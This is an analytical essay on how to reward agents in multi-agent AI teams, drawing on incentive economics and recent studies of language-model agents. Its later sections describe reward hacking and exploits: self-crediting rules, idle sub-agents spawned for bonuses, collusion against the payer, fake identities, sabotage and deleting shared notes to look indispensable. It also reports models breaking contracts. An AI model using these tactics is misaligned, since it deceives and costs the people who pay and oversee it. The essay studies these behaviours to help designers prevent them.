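In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget of tokens that is too small for all their jobs. The coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% with Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5. The share of agents that acted at all fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16 with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

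This resembles free-riding, although doing nothing can be the right choice for an agent when its user's jobs matter less than the others. The larger teams' low scores show that they didn't make this choice well. Those scores were especially strongly associated with spending on jobs that never finished. In a related setting, where agents had to merge code changes before a deadline, the coordinator almost always merged the more valuable of two changes first, while teams did so for 19% to 49% of pairs.

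Paliskara and colleagues closed much of the gap without changing any agent's goals. In the token-budget setting, they added an agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Teams of four and eight users then did better than the coordinator. In the clinic, better instructions on booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

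In another setting, agents acting as personal assistants placed group orders and often checked out before reading a message about what someone else needed. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed orders, 73% succeeded with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without the rule.

This setup most resembles a reward scheme in which each agent keeps its own user's value and receives nothing for anyone else's. But Paliskara and colleagues neither trained the agents nor gave them numerical rewards. The coordinator also had more information than the teams because it saw every request in one place. Separate goals, missing information and poor timing all contribute to the gap between the teams and the coordinator, so the gap can't show how much a larger stake in the other users' results would help.

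### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies trains language models on the same task with different marginal shares and a fixed cost of effort:

| Study | Did it train agents? | What did each agent receive? | Did it test shares below one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | The full score, in some versions with extra credit for influence and restarts | No |
| *Who Deserves the Reward?* | Yes | The team's score plus its own credit | No |
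| Yang and colleagues | No | Nothing; the paper proposes Shapley credit | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | No | Nothing; the paper measures credit | No |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | No | Shared goals, without rewards | No |
| Paliskara and colleagues | No | One user's request, without rewards | No |

The closest evidence comes from two other kinds of experiment. Malenfant varied the share while keeping the cost fixed, but only by stating the payoffs in a prompt. The experiments on reward exchange varied how much of its own reward each agent kept during training, but those agents played games and didn't use language.

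A simple, direct test of whether fractional credit reduces effort would be to train several copies of the same team on the same questions, penalizing each agent for its own tokens. Each agent would receive the whole score in one copy, half in another and a quarter in a third. If fractional credit matters, agents with smaller shares should write less and solve fewer hard problems. In a fourth copy, each agent would receive half the score and half the token penalty. Its best policy would be the same as with the full score and full penalty, so if these agents also did too little, the cause would have to be something other than their share.

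## Bonuses, outside funds and contracts

A designer who trains agents can give each one the full value of the result, because reward in training is only a number. Agents that work for different owners must be rewarded with something scarcer, such as money or computing time, which somebody has to supply. Holmström's theorem shows that effort can't be efficient if the agents split the joint result based only on its value. For efficient effort, the team needs either more information about who did what or an outsider to cover the difference when the rewards exceed the result. If the agents have separate owners, the team usually also needs an enforceable contract.

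### A group bonus

Holmström proposed a bonus that the whole team loses if the result falls short. For the two agents with b = 0.5, efficient efforts of 12 each produce a team value of 216. An outsider could take the result and pay each agent 100 if V reaches 216 and nothing otherwise. If agent 2 works at 12, agent 1 can do the same and net 100 − 72 = 28. With any less effort it would lose the whole bonus, so its best alternative is to do nothing and net 0. Efficient effort is therefore an equilibrium, and the outsider keeps 216 − 200 = 16.

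It is also an equilibrium for both agents to do nothing. If agent 2 is idle, agent 1 would have to work at 36 to reach the target, at a cost of 648. An agent gives up whenever it expects its partner to work at less than about 10, because making up the difference would cost more than the bonus. Agents that start from low effort and learn by trial and error would rarely earn the bonus. There are also lopsided equilibria. In one, agent 1 works at 14 and nets 2, while agent 2 works at about 10.2 and nets about 48.

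A smoother scheme avoids the idle equilibrium by having each agent pay the outsider 108 in advance and then receive the whole of V. This is a team reward with an entry fee, and its only equilibrium is for both agents to work at 12, which nets each of them 36. But each agent needs 108 to start with and could lose much of it. If its partner did nothing, an agent would end up at −90 even with its best choice of effort.

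### Who keeps what the team forfeits

Under the group bonus, the outsider earns 16 if the team succeeds. If the team just misses, the outsider pays no bonuses and keeps the whole result. Suppose the outsider secretly pays 100 to agent 1 to work at 11.9 instead of 12. The value of the result drops to 214.8, and the outsider keeps 114.8 after the bribe. Agent 1 nets slightly more than 29 instead of 28, and agent 2 loses 72.

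Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this temptation could explain why firms use such schemes less than active monitoring, even though the schemes would save the cost of supervision. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, worked out when the outsider could cheat and designed a payment that removes the incentive to do so. In the example, a flat fee of 16 would remove it, provided that nobody could keep the forfeited value. The entry-fee scheme only reduces the temptation, because the outsider still gains 1.2, but no more, if team value falls by 1.2. The danger is greatest when the outsider also judges the result, because a client who decides whether a program meets the target can reject a good one.

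The agents could do without an outsider by agreeing to destroy the result if it falls short. But as Rasmusen points out, they would want to cancel that agreement as soon as they missed the target. If the result were worth 214.8, they could share it and get 107.4 each, more than the bonus. If they expect to do this, they are back to an equal split, and effort falls towards 4. Holmström suggested adding an outsider who gains from a shortfall, because that person would block any renegotiation. But the outsider would then also have a reason to cause the shortfall.

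Rasmusen's random fines for agents that dislike risk avoid this conflict, because the money stays in the team. If the two agents miss the target, a coin toss decides which of them pays a fine F to the other, who also takes the whole result. An agent whose partner works at 12 could cut its own effort to 6 and net 54 on average instead of 36, before any fine. If it gives each unit it pays in fines twice the weight of each unit it receives, the fines make it worse off by F/2 on average. This outweighs the gain of 18 when F is above 36.

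Both agents would still prefer to cancel the coin toss after a shortfall. Rasmusen proposes holding it immediately and automatically, because the winner will then block any change. If the joint result takes time to appear, the agents can toss the coin before anyone knows what it is. An agent that has worked properly has no reason to object to an early toss, so one that objects must have shirked. As with the group bonus, efficient effort may not be the only equilibrium.

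### Ranking the agents

Some information about individual effort can restore efficiency without outside money or risk-averse agents. Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer (2014), in *How to share it out*, show that even a noisy ranking of the agents' efforts is enough in their model, where identical agents produce a result that depends on the sum of their efforts. The agents divide the whole result among themselves, and those ranked higher get larger shares.

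The same idea works in the example with b = 0.5. Suppose a checker compares the two agents' work and ranks agent 1 first with probability

e1² / (e1² + e2²)

An agent that works twice as hard as its partner therefore comes first 80% of the time. The winner receives 5/6 of V and the loser 1/6. If both put in 12 units of effort, one more unit from either agent adds 12 to team value, and that agent gets half of this on average, or 6. The extra unit also raises its chance of winning by 1/24, and the winner gets 144 more than the loser, so this adds another 6. The total gain of 12 equals the marginal cost of effort, so both agents work at the efficient level.

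The size of the prize has to match the accuracy of the ranking. If the winner took everything, both agents would work at 18 and the surplus would fall from 72 to 54. If the ranking were noisier, so that an agent working twice as hard as the other won only two thirds of the time, the winner would need 7/6 of V and the loser would have to pay a fine. Itoh found that a ranking also gives agents a reason to withhold help from each other.

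Gershkov and colleagues mainly study a harder case, in which a team leader knows how productive the project is and the others don't. The leader may exaggerate its productivity to make the others work harder. They show that a ranking-based rule can make the leader report truthfully and everyone work efficiently. They also cite a result by Strausz that efficiency is possible when agents work one after another and can observe what their predecessors did. This resembles a pipeline in which each AI agent reads the previous one's output.

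### Rewarding a breakthrough

When agents search for a proof or the cause of a bug, usually one agent finds it, and the log records which one. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, finds that knowing who made the breakthrough can be enough for efficiency. In the model, each agent divides its time between safe work with a steady payoff and research that may lead to a breakthrough. The longer the agents search without success, the less likely a breakthrough is to be possible, and at some point they should stop.

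Agents stop searching at the wrong time whether they split the income from a breakthrough equally or the winner takes it all. Suppose four agents can each earn 1 a day from safe work, and a breakthrough would raise the team's total income to 10 a day. With an equal split, each agent would earn 2.5 a day after a breakthrough no matter who made it, so each has a reason to leave the search to the others. If the agent that made the breakthrough got everything, the others would drop from 1 to 0, so agents would search for too long to avoid being beaten.

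The efficient rule gives each loser exactly what safe work pays. In the example, the three losers get 1 each and the winner gets 7, so the payments still add up to 10. A teammate's success then doesn't change an agent's income, while the agent's own success raises it by 6. The team also gains 6, so the agent's marginal share is one.

The rule works even if agents can't observe one another's effort. Wu shows that if nobody can tell who made the breakthrough, it is enough to know how hard each agent was working when it happened, without knowing their earlier effort. But the rule can fail when some agents are better at research than others, because a single bonus can suit only the most productive ones. It also treats a breakthrough as the work of one agent, so if the winner built on a teammate's partial proof, the rule would pay the teammate nothing extra.

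### What a fixed budget can buy

Sometimes the designer has a fixed sum to hand out, whatever the team produces. *Moral Hazard and Target Budgets* (Ishiguro and Yasuda, 2018) points out that an employer who alone sees the workers' output has a reason to understate it and pay less, but gains nothing by doing so if the total payroll is fixed. The paper also proves that a fixed payroll costs the employer nothing if at least two workers are indifferent to risk. Those two absorb whatever is left over after everyone's individual pay.

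With two agents whose efforts are independent, the employer could set aside 72 and pay agent 1

36 + 6e1 − 6e2

and agent 2 the reverse. Each agent keeps the full value of its own output, so both work at 6, and the total is always 72. With complements the scheme works less well. If the employer pays 36 plus the difference between the two agents' difference rewards, their joint term cancels out. Both agents still work at 6, when with b = 0.5 they should work at 12.

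Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a buyer who can see which agents take part but doesn't know what it costs them. A platform that pays people for videos or datasets is in this position. The buyer has a budget B, and each agent decides whether to join. Their rule pays an agent in proportion to its marginal contribution:

payment to agent i = B · [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S)

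Here v(S) is the value that the participating agents S produce. If each agent adds less value to a larger group than to a smaller one, these payments never exceed the budget.

An agent with cost c gains by joining exactly when doing so raises

v(S) · Π(1 − cj/B)

where the product runs over all participating agents. The same is true of leaving. This quantity therefore plays the same role as the potential under Shapley credit, and an equilibrium without randomised choices always exists, provided that each cost is below the budget. If no agent's cost exceeds a fraction λ of the budget, every equilibrium achieves at least

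(1 − λ) / (2 − λ)

of the value that a buyer who knew all the costs could afford. This is 47% for λ = 0.1 and approaches one half as costs become small relative to the budget.

Suppose the budget is 100. One agent adds 100 to the value and has no costs, while ten others each add 11 at a cost of 10. The buyer could cover everyone's costs and get 210. But once the first agent has joined, another would receive only 100 × 11/111 = 9.9, slightly less than its cost, so all ten stay out and the buyer gets 100. The first agent receives the whole budget, and the buyer has no way of knowing that its work costs it nothing.

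Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half of the best value, even if it treats each agent differently. One drawback of dividing the budget in proportion to Shapley credit is that there may be no equilibrium without randomised choices. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues guarantee such an equilibrium when agents divide the value itself, but here they divide a fixed budget, so when one agent adds value, the others' payments can shrink. Agents that learn to do at least as well on average as any single fixed choice still secure about half of the best value under either rule.

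The guarantee depends on the assumptions about costs and value. If one agent's cost can use up the whole budget, every deterministic rule can fail badly, but a rule that randomly chooses between marginal-contribution payments and selecting a single agent guarantees a third. When agents' contributions are complements, the payments can exceed the budget. For example, if a program is worthless without both agents' work, each agent's marginal contribution is the whole value, and the rule would pay out 2B, twice the budget.

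*Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* gives a similar guarantee of one half for agents that divide the value they produce and have a fixed amount of effort. The guarantee holds even when the agents don't know one another's abilities. If they instead choose how much to work and bear the cost, the worst equilibrium still achieves a constant fraction of the best surplus, however many agents there are, as long as each unit of effort costs more than the last. That fraction can shrink in proportion to the number of agents if every unit costs the same.

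### Paying for effort that nobody sees

The buyer in *Compensation Design* sees the agents' actions but not their costs. Research on multi-agent contracts assumes the opposite. In the model that *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026) describes, a principal knows what effort costs each agent but sees only whether the project succeeds. Success is worth 1, and the principal promises agent i a payment αi if it happens. If the agent's effort raises the chance of success by fi and costs ci, the agent works only if

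αi · fi ≥ ci

The smallest sufficient payment is therefore ci/fi. In the earlier bug search, one search succeeds with probability 0.8 and a second adds only 0.16. Suppose each search now costs 0.04. The principal has to offer 0.04/0.8 = 0.05 to get one agent to search, which leaves the principal 0.76 on average. Getting both agents to search requires offering each of them 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, which leaves only 0.48. The principal therefore hires one agent, although hiring two would raise the total surplus from 0.76 to 0.88.

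Here the underinvestment comes from the principal's choice of team rather than from agents shirking. The agents on the team work because their payments cover their costs, but the principal leaves other useful work undone because inducing it would require giving agents too large a share of the result.

Working out which agents to pay is hard when there are many of them. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) gives efficient algorithms that get within a constant factor of the principal's best possible profit when efforts have diminishing returns, and proves that no efficient algorithm can improve on a constant factor. For a broader class of value functions, the loss can grow with the square root of the number of agents. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) shows that the known guarantees still hold, up to constant factors, when the principal has a limited budget.

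### Contracts between learning agents

Agents can also agree to transfer reward to one another. In Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell's *Get It in Writing* (2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game starts, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The contract moves reward between agents depending on what they do, without changing the total. Agents can still choose any action, but they can't evade the transfers, which are automatic. The agents choose the terms themselves, whereas in reward exchange the designer sets one fraction for everybody.

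Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. If they sign a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both gain by signing because they would otherwise both defect.

In the two-agent example with b = 0.5 and an equal split, the agents could agree that any agent whose effort is below 12 pays 41 to the other. The most an agent can gain by shirking is 40.5, when its partner does nothing, so 12 becomes its best choice however little the partner does. Without a contract, each agent would net 20, so agent 1 could demand a signing fee of up to 16. A fee of 16 would leave agent 2 with the same 20 and agent 1 with 52 of the total surplus of 72.

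Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the agents can write detailed enough contracts, every equilibrium (in a stricter form of Nash equilibrium that rules out empty threats) maximises total reward, and the proposer takes the entire gain. The result requires a single proposer, because with two or more, agents may distort their behaviour to improve their bargaining position. It also requires the contract to depend on what each agent did, or on later events that reveal who deviated. If the agents could observe only the team value V, the transfers would just be another way of dividing it, and Holmström's theorem would apply again.

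The experiments covered five games with two, four and eight agents. One of them, Public Goods, resembles the problem of effort in teams. Each agent invests between 0 and 1, the total grows by 20%, and all n agents share it equally, so an agent gets back 1.2/n for each unit it invests. The contracts charge an agent θ for each unit it doesn't invest and divide the money among the others. Investing everything becomes worthwhile if θ is above 0.4 with two agents and above 0.85 with eight, both below the maximum of 1.2.

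In the two simple games, Public Goods and the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that learned separately did poorly, and letting them voluntarily give each other reward didn't fix this. Contracts raised total reward to the best possible level or close to it. In more complex games, such as a version of Clean Up where agents could pay for each piece of waste removed, ordinary training sometimes settled on poor contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore spent most of the training on randomly chosen contracts, so that the agents learned what each contract was worth before they began proposing and accepting them. With this method, contracts did at least as well as a central controller in every complex game except an apple-harvesting game with only two agents, who had so much room that they hardly affected each other. But people had designed the terms of every contract in advance, and the agents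 chose only a single number.

### Contracts between language models

Language models can write contract terms themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on four games in which selfish play leads to a poor result. In one game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a common pot, and each unit contributed becomes 1.5 units, which the players share equally. In the contract condition, every model proposed payments tied to actions, the models voted on the proposals, and the winning proposal took effect if all of them accepted it.

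The table compares contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. A score of 0% is what players get if all of them defect, and 100% is what they get if all cooperate. The last column simulates a population in which models that earn more become more common:

| Condition | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with their past actions visible | 32% | – |
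| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, selection made cooperation even rarer because models that contributed earned less, but with contracts it favoured models that cooperated. In the common-pot game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. But the gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues note that rejecting every contract and defecting remains an equilibrium.

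The form of the contract can matter as much as its terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models cross a board of coloured squares. Each square costs a chip of its colour, and each player starts with chips of mostly one colour. Players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they broke 32% of those promises. Contracts that a program enforced raised total reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

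On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with a programmed one. With a plain-language contract, which was the text of the negotiation that a judge model reread at every move, the rate was 46%. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and neither covered quite enough. But players with a plain-language contract proposed fewer than half as many further trades as those with a programmed one, and usually cited the contract when they refused a trade.

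Programmed contracts mostly helped the weaker player. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's reward rose by 68%, while the other's didn't change significantly. The stronger player therefore didn't claim the gains that a perfectly rational proposer would have. The models were mostly small or older, and all but one played each board only once per condition.

Contracts without enforcement are much less reliable. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol to maximise their own payoff as customers or suppliers under an 11-week catering contract. Each model's partner was a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did. The only penalty for a breach was losing the program's cooperation.

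The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer, and it typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived. As a supplier, Opus 5 broke 42% of contracts. In one case it delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped. The models were no more reliable when contracts were easier to fulfil, so difficulty was not the main cause.

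Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 3% and 13%. It also lowered their payoffs, and suppliers earned much less than a simple program that honored its contracts. An owner who cares only about profit would so have little reason to add such an instruction. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable contracts between agents will probably need real institutional incentives.

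## How agents can exploit a credit scheme

An agent can collect credit for value it didn't add without breaking its contract, so it leaves no evidence of a breach. An early example comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built to invent its own rules of thumb. As Lenat explains in *Nature of Heuristics III*, Eurisko scored the usefulness of each rule on a scale up to 1,000 and recorded which rule had created each new concept. One of the first rules it invented soon scored 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared.

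Language models have exploited credit schemes in similar ways. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes orchestrators, which are agents that assign work to sub-agents. When training gave them a bonus for running sub-agents in parallel, they started sub-agents that did nothing useful. The training method for the Kimi models counters this by adding a reward when sub-agents finish their assigned work. Other agents received credit for successful tool calls and made many redundant ones, until designers made that credit depend on the result of the whole task.

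These agents exploited rewards for activity. Rewards based on team value close such loopholes, but agents can exploit them in other ways.

### Collusion

Difference rewards lead an agent to efficient effort if it decides alone. Agents that decide together may do better by choosing something else. In the two-agent example with b = 0.5, each agent's reward includes the whole joint term, so the pair's combined reward minus its costs is

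6(e1 + e2) + e1·e2 − e1²/2 − e2²/2

If both choose the same effort e, this equals 12e, which keeps rising. Suppose neither agent can exceed an effort of 20:

| | Agents decide alone | Agents coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, each agent | 12 | 20 |
| Team value V | 216 | 440 |
| Total paid to agents | 288 | 640 |
| Total private cost | 144 | 400 |
| Agents' joint net gain | 144 | 240 |
| Surplus | 72 | 40 |

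The agents gain 96 by coordinating, the surplus falls by 32, and the payer pays 640 for a result worth 440. When efforts are substitutes (b = −0.5), the agents would collude to cut their total effort from 8 to 6, which raises their joint gain from 16 to 18. When efforts are independent, the rewards sum to V and the agents gain nothing by colluding.

A team reward is even easier to exploit. With b = 0.5, if the pair moves from 12 to 20, its joint gain rises from 288 to 480, and the payer pays out 880.

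Agents with separate owners would find this agreement hard to keep, because if one works at 20, the other does best by working at 16, which nets it 128 instead of 120. But the automatic contracts that help agents cooperate could also help them collude against whoever pays them. An owner of both agents doesn't need a contract, because it can train them on the sum of their rewards.

Collusion by the whole team does no harm if the payments always sum to V, because the agents' joint gain is then the surplus. A pair on an equal split or Shapley credit would therefore agree on 12 each. But if the total is fixed, like the payroll of 72 in the earlier example, a coordinated pair would produce nothing and share the 72, because their total pay doesn't depend on what they produce.

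The rule that Anagnostides and colleagues propose for dividing a fixed budget has a milder version of this weakness. Suppose the budget is 100 and two agents can each add 10 to the value at a cost of 10. If both join, each receives 50 and their combined profit is 80. If only one joins, it receives the whole 100 and their combined profit rises to 90, but the buyer gets half the value.

A payer that knows which agents are coordinating can treat them as one agent and pay the group a single difference reward. Another defence is to raise the default effort from 0 to 12. The pair's joint gain is then the same at every common level of effort, so the agents gain nothing by moving together from 12 to 20. The payer then has to know the efficient effort and pay each agent at least 72 to take part.

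These results follow from the payoffs, and the main experiments on difference rewards don't test them. In the bar problem, for example, each of the 168 agents learned separately.

Shapley credit also resists some subtler manipulations. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) proves that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom under which no group gains by lowering its own worth or shifting worth among its subgroups. The result assumes a fixed list of agents, but agents may be able to change the list.

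### False identities

Under an equal split between two agents, an agent that registers twice raises its share from 1/2 to 2/3. With b = 0.5, its effort rises from 4 to 4.9 and its partner's falls from 4 to 2.8. Its own net reward rises from 20 to 23.5, but the surplus drops from 40 to 37.4. If the partner also registers twice, each agent's share returns to 1/2, and each again has a reason to add another registration. Under a team reward, each extra registration earns the agent another full V.

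Shapley credit and difference rewards don't depend directly on the number of identities, but an agent can still gain by splitting. The result depends on whether its new identities are parts that are both necessary or copies that can replace each other. Suppose agents A and B work on a task worth 100, and A appears as two identities. The table shows A's total credit:

| Task | Scheme | One identity | Two necessary parts | Two redundant copies |
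|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both agents | Shapley credit | 50 | 67 | 33 |
| Needs both agents | Difference reward | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Either agent is enough | Shapley credit | 50 | 33 | 67 |
| Either agent is enough | Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With difference rewards, redundant copies earn nothing, because removing one of them changes nothing. Necessary parts each earn the full 100.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, use the 50-to-67 case to prove an impossibility theorem. No scheme can give every reported identity its exact Shapley credit and also ensure that nobody ever gains by splitting. If a task needs n agents and one of them splits into k necessary parts, its credit grows by a factor of

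nk / (n + k − 1)

In a team of ten, splitting in two raises an agent's credit by 82%.

Charging a fee for each extra identity can remove this gain. In the two-agent task, A gains 16.7 from a second identity and another 8.3 from a third, so a fee of 17 per extra identity deters all splitting. Under difference rewards, each extra identity that is necessary to the task brings another 100, so the fee would have to exceed the value of the whole task.

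Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that an agent never lowers its total Shapley credit by making one redundant copy of itself, provided agents add less to larger groups than to smaller ones. In their example, an agent adds 3 on its own, 2 on average to one teammate and 1 to both. Its Shapley credit is the average of these, 2, because it is equally likely to join first, second or third. After it makes a copy, only whichever of the two joins first adds anything, and that one is more likely to join early, when it adds most. The weights on 3, 2 and 1 shift from a third each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the total credit rises to 2.33. It approaches 3 as the agent makes more copies.

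Han and colleagues compare this with the Banzhaf value, which averages an agent's contribution over all possible groups of teammates, giving each group equal weight. In the same example, it stays at 2 after one copy and falls to 1.5 after two. But Banzhaf credits generally don't sum to the team's value. Leave-one-out credit falls from 1 to 0 after a single copy, which deters cheating but also gives nothing to honest agents that happen to duplicate each other's work.

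Burnat and Davidson measured these effects in a simulated data market, where eight providers supply examples for training a classifier. One provider splits its data among three identities or combines splitting with duplication. The table shows its payment as a multiple of what it would have earned honestly:

| Payment rule | Splitting | Splitting and duplicating |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payment per identity | 2.40 | 2.39 |
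| Shapley credit | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Shapley credit after grouping similar examples | 1.61 | 0.96 |

The leave-one-out figures are very noisy, with standard errors of about 0.4.

The last row shows their proposed defence, which groups nearly identical examples and calculates credit for the groups. It removes the gain from duplication but doesn't reduce the gain from clean splits, because the parts don't resemble each other. Only a version given the true owner of each identity brought the gain from clean splits down to 1.00.

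When the similarity threshold was too loose, grouping merged honest providers' data and raised the gain from splitting to 1.84. The thresholds that worked also varied with the type of data. In one image test, the defence worked at thresholds of 0.90 and above, but in one text test it worked at 0.90 and below and failed at 0.95.

Burnat and Davidson scripted these attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that learning agents would discover them. A designer who trains a fixed team can set the number of identities. The danger is greater when agents can start sub-agents or belong to outside owners. If one agent divides a job between two sub-agents that are both necessary, their outputs may share nothing except their origin. The designer can prevent the parent from gaining by the split by calculating one credit for the parent and all its sub-agents together.

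### Making oneself indispensable

An agent can also raise its measured contribution by making the team worse off without it. Suppose two agents produce 100 together and 60 if either works alone. Agent 1 then deletes some shared notes that it has memorised. The team's result falls slightly, to 95, but agent 2 alone could now produce only 30:

| Scheme | Agent 1's reward before | Agent 1's reward after |
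|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 47.5 |
| Team reward | 100 | 95 |
| Shapley credit | 50 | 62.5 |
| Difference reward | 40 | 65 |

The proof that difference rewards align incentives assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the subtracted term, which is the team's value without the agent. Deleting the notes lowers that term by 30 and team value by only 5, so the agent gains 25. Under Shapley credit, which counts half of each change, the agent gains 12.5. This exploit doesn't work on the equal split or the team reward, because neither depends on what the team could have done without the agent.

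Ben-Gal and Tong's training method relies on the same assumption, because the baselines it subtracts must not depend, on average, on what the agent outputs. An agent can break this condition if it can change how well its teammates would do without it. Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments don't test this, because their agents answered in parallel and couldn't change each other's work.

Within a single run, the designer can fix the problem by starting the comparison from a point before the agent first acted. The notes then still exist when agent 2 works alone, so the subtracted term stays at 60. Agent 1's difference reward falls from 40 to 35, a drop equal to the loss in team value. The replays that Yang and colleagues propose for Shapley credit already work this way.

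The replay doesn't help if the damage happened in an earlier run. If agents have shared a folder for weeks, a replay started today begins with the notes already missing. Teammates may also have learned to rely on the agent, so they would do badly in a replay without it even if nobody had deleted anything. The designer could keep old copies of the folder and of the teammates' policies, but those comparisons would become less relevant as the work progressed.

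### Sabotage and credit hoarding

Some schemes, such as rankings, reward an agent directly for its teammates' failures. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), a study of this problem among human employees, the economist Edward Lazear concluded that firms may do better with more equal pay when employees can harm one another, because a wider pay gap between ranks encourages sabotage as well as harder work.

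Under the fixed payroll of 72, agent 1 is paid 36 + 6e1 − 6e2, so its pay rises by 6 for every unit of agent 2's effort that it destroys. Agent 1 gains from this sabotage if destroying a unit costs it less than 6.

Under the ranking scheme that gives the winner 5/6 of V, an agent that sabotages its partner just breaks even. When both agents work at 12, destroying a unit of the partner's effort lowers V by 12, so the saboteur loses 6 on average. Its better chance of winning is worth 6, which offsets the loss, so it has no reason to sabotage if doing so takes any effort. If the winner takes everything, both agents work at 18. The saboteur then loses 7.5 for each unit it destroys but gains 10.5 from its better chance of winning. When the prize is larger than efficiency requires, agents therefore work too hard and also sabotage each other.

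Rewarding only the agent whose answer a router selects creates a similar problem. In Ben-Gal and Tong's two-agent example, agent 1's answer is wrong and agent 2's is right. The router selects agent 1's answer 80% of the time, so agent 1's presence lowers the chance of a correct result from 100% to 20%. But agent 1 receives a reward of zero, as if it had done no harm. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the resulting bias in training equals the reward an agent takes from its competitors. The bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers, but then the router can't pick the best one.

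Yang and colleagues discuss a related risk, credit hoarding, in which one language model dominates the work and suppresses the others to increase its own credit. They argue that Shapley credit prevents this because sabotage reduces the total to be divided and so can't raise an agent's own share. This isn't always true. Suppose the two agents again produce 100 together and 60 alone. Agent 1 stops handing tasks to agent 2 and does everything itself. It could now produce 90 alone, but the team's result drops to 95. Agent 1's Shapley credit becomes

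½(90 + 95 − 60) = 62.5

Agent 1 receives more for hoarding than the 50 it received for cooperating. Replaying the run doesn't help, because agent 2 could still produce 60 without agent 1. A difference reward would prevent the hoarding, because agent 1 would receive 35 instead of 40.

Yang and colleagues' second safeguard, dividing an agent's credit among its messages, doesn't help either, because the agent's total stays the same. Their work is theoretical, and the closest observations in trained or deployed models have other explanations. In ReMA, the planner took over the reasoning agent's calculations even though both received the full score. The language model o3 withheld information from teammates when it had nothing to gain from it. A dominant or unhelpful agent is therefore not enough to show that the credit scheme is at fault.

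### Conserving total credit

Agents can collude under difference rewards because they can change the gap between their total reward and the team's value. A designer can rule this out by conserving credit, which means keeping that gap fixed. Agents can then gain reward only if the team's value rises or other agents lose reward.

Researchers have studied this idea longest in market-based learning, where programs trade the right to act. In John Holland's early version, the "bucket brigade", rules bid to act and paid their bids to the rules that had acted before them. In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out that Holland's system didn't conserve credit, so money could appear from nothing and cause inflation. Schmidhuber's later systems conserved credit but didn't strictly enforce property rights, and agents could still steal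 money from one another.

Eric Baum's system, Hayek, enforces both property rights and conservation of money. In each round, agents bid for ownership of the whole task. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, and then collects any reward from the world plus the next owner's bid. Suppose a planner buys the task for 10, a coder pays the planner 40, a tester pays the coder 70, and the finished program earns 100. Each agent profits by 30, and these profits plus the planner's initial payment of 10 add up to the 100 the program earned.

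Extra identities create no money in this system. If one owner controls both the coder and the tester, the payment of 70 between them leaves the owner's total unchanged. An agent that creates a new agent also has to supply the new agent's starting capital.

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) tested these rules on a task in which agents rearrange coloured blocks to match a given stack. The full system learned to solve almost all problems with stacks 200 blocks high. When Baum and Durdanovic broke the conservation of money in various ways, the agents learned to exploit every way of creating money without solving the hard problems. This is some of the clearest evidence that learning agents find such loopholes. Baum and Durdanovic also weakened property rights by choosing each winner at random, with higher bidders more likely to win.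 In those runs, the agents never solved problems with more than six blocks.

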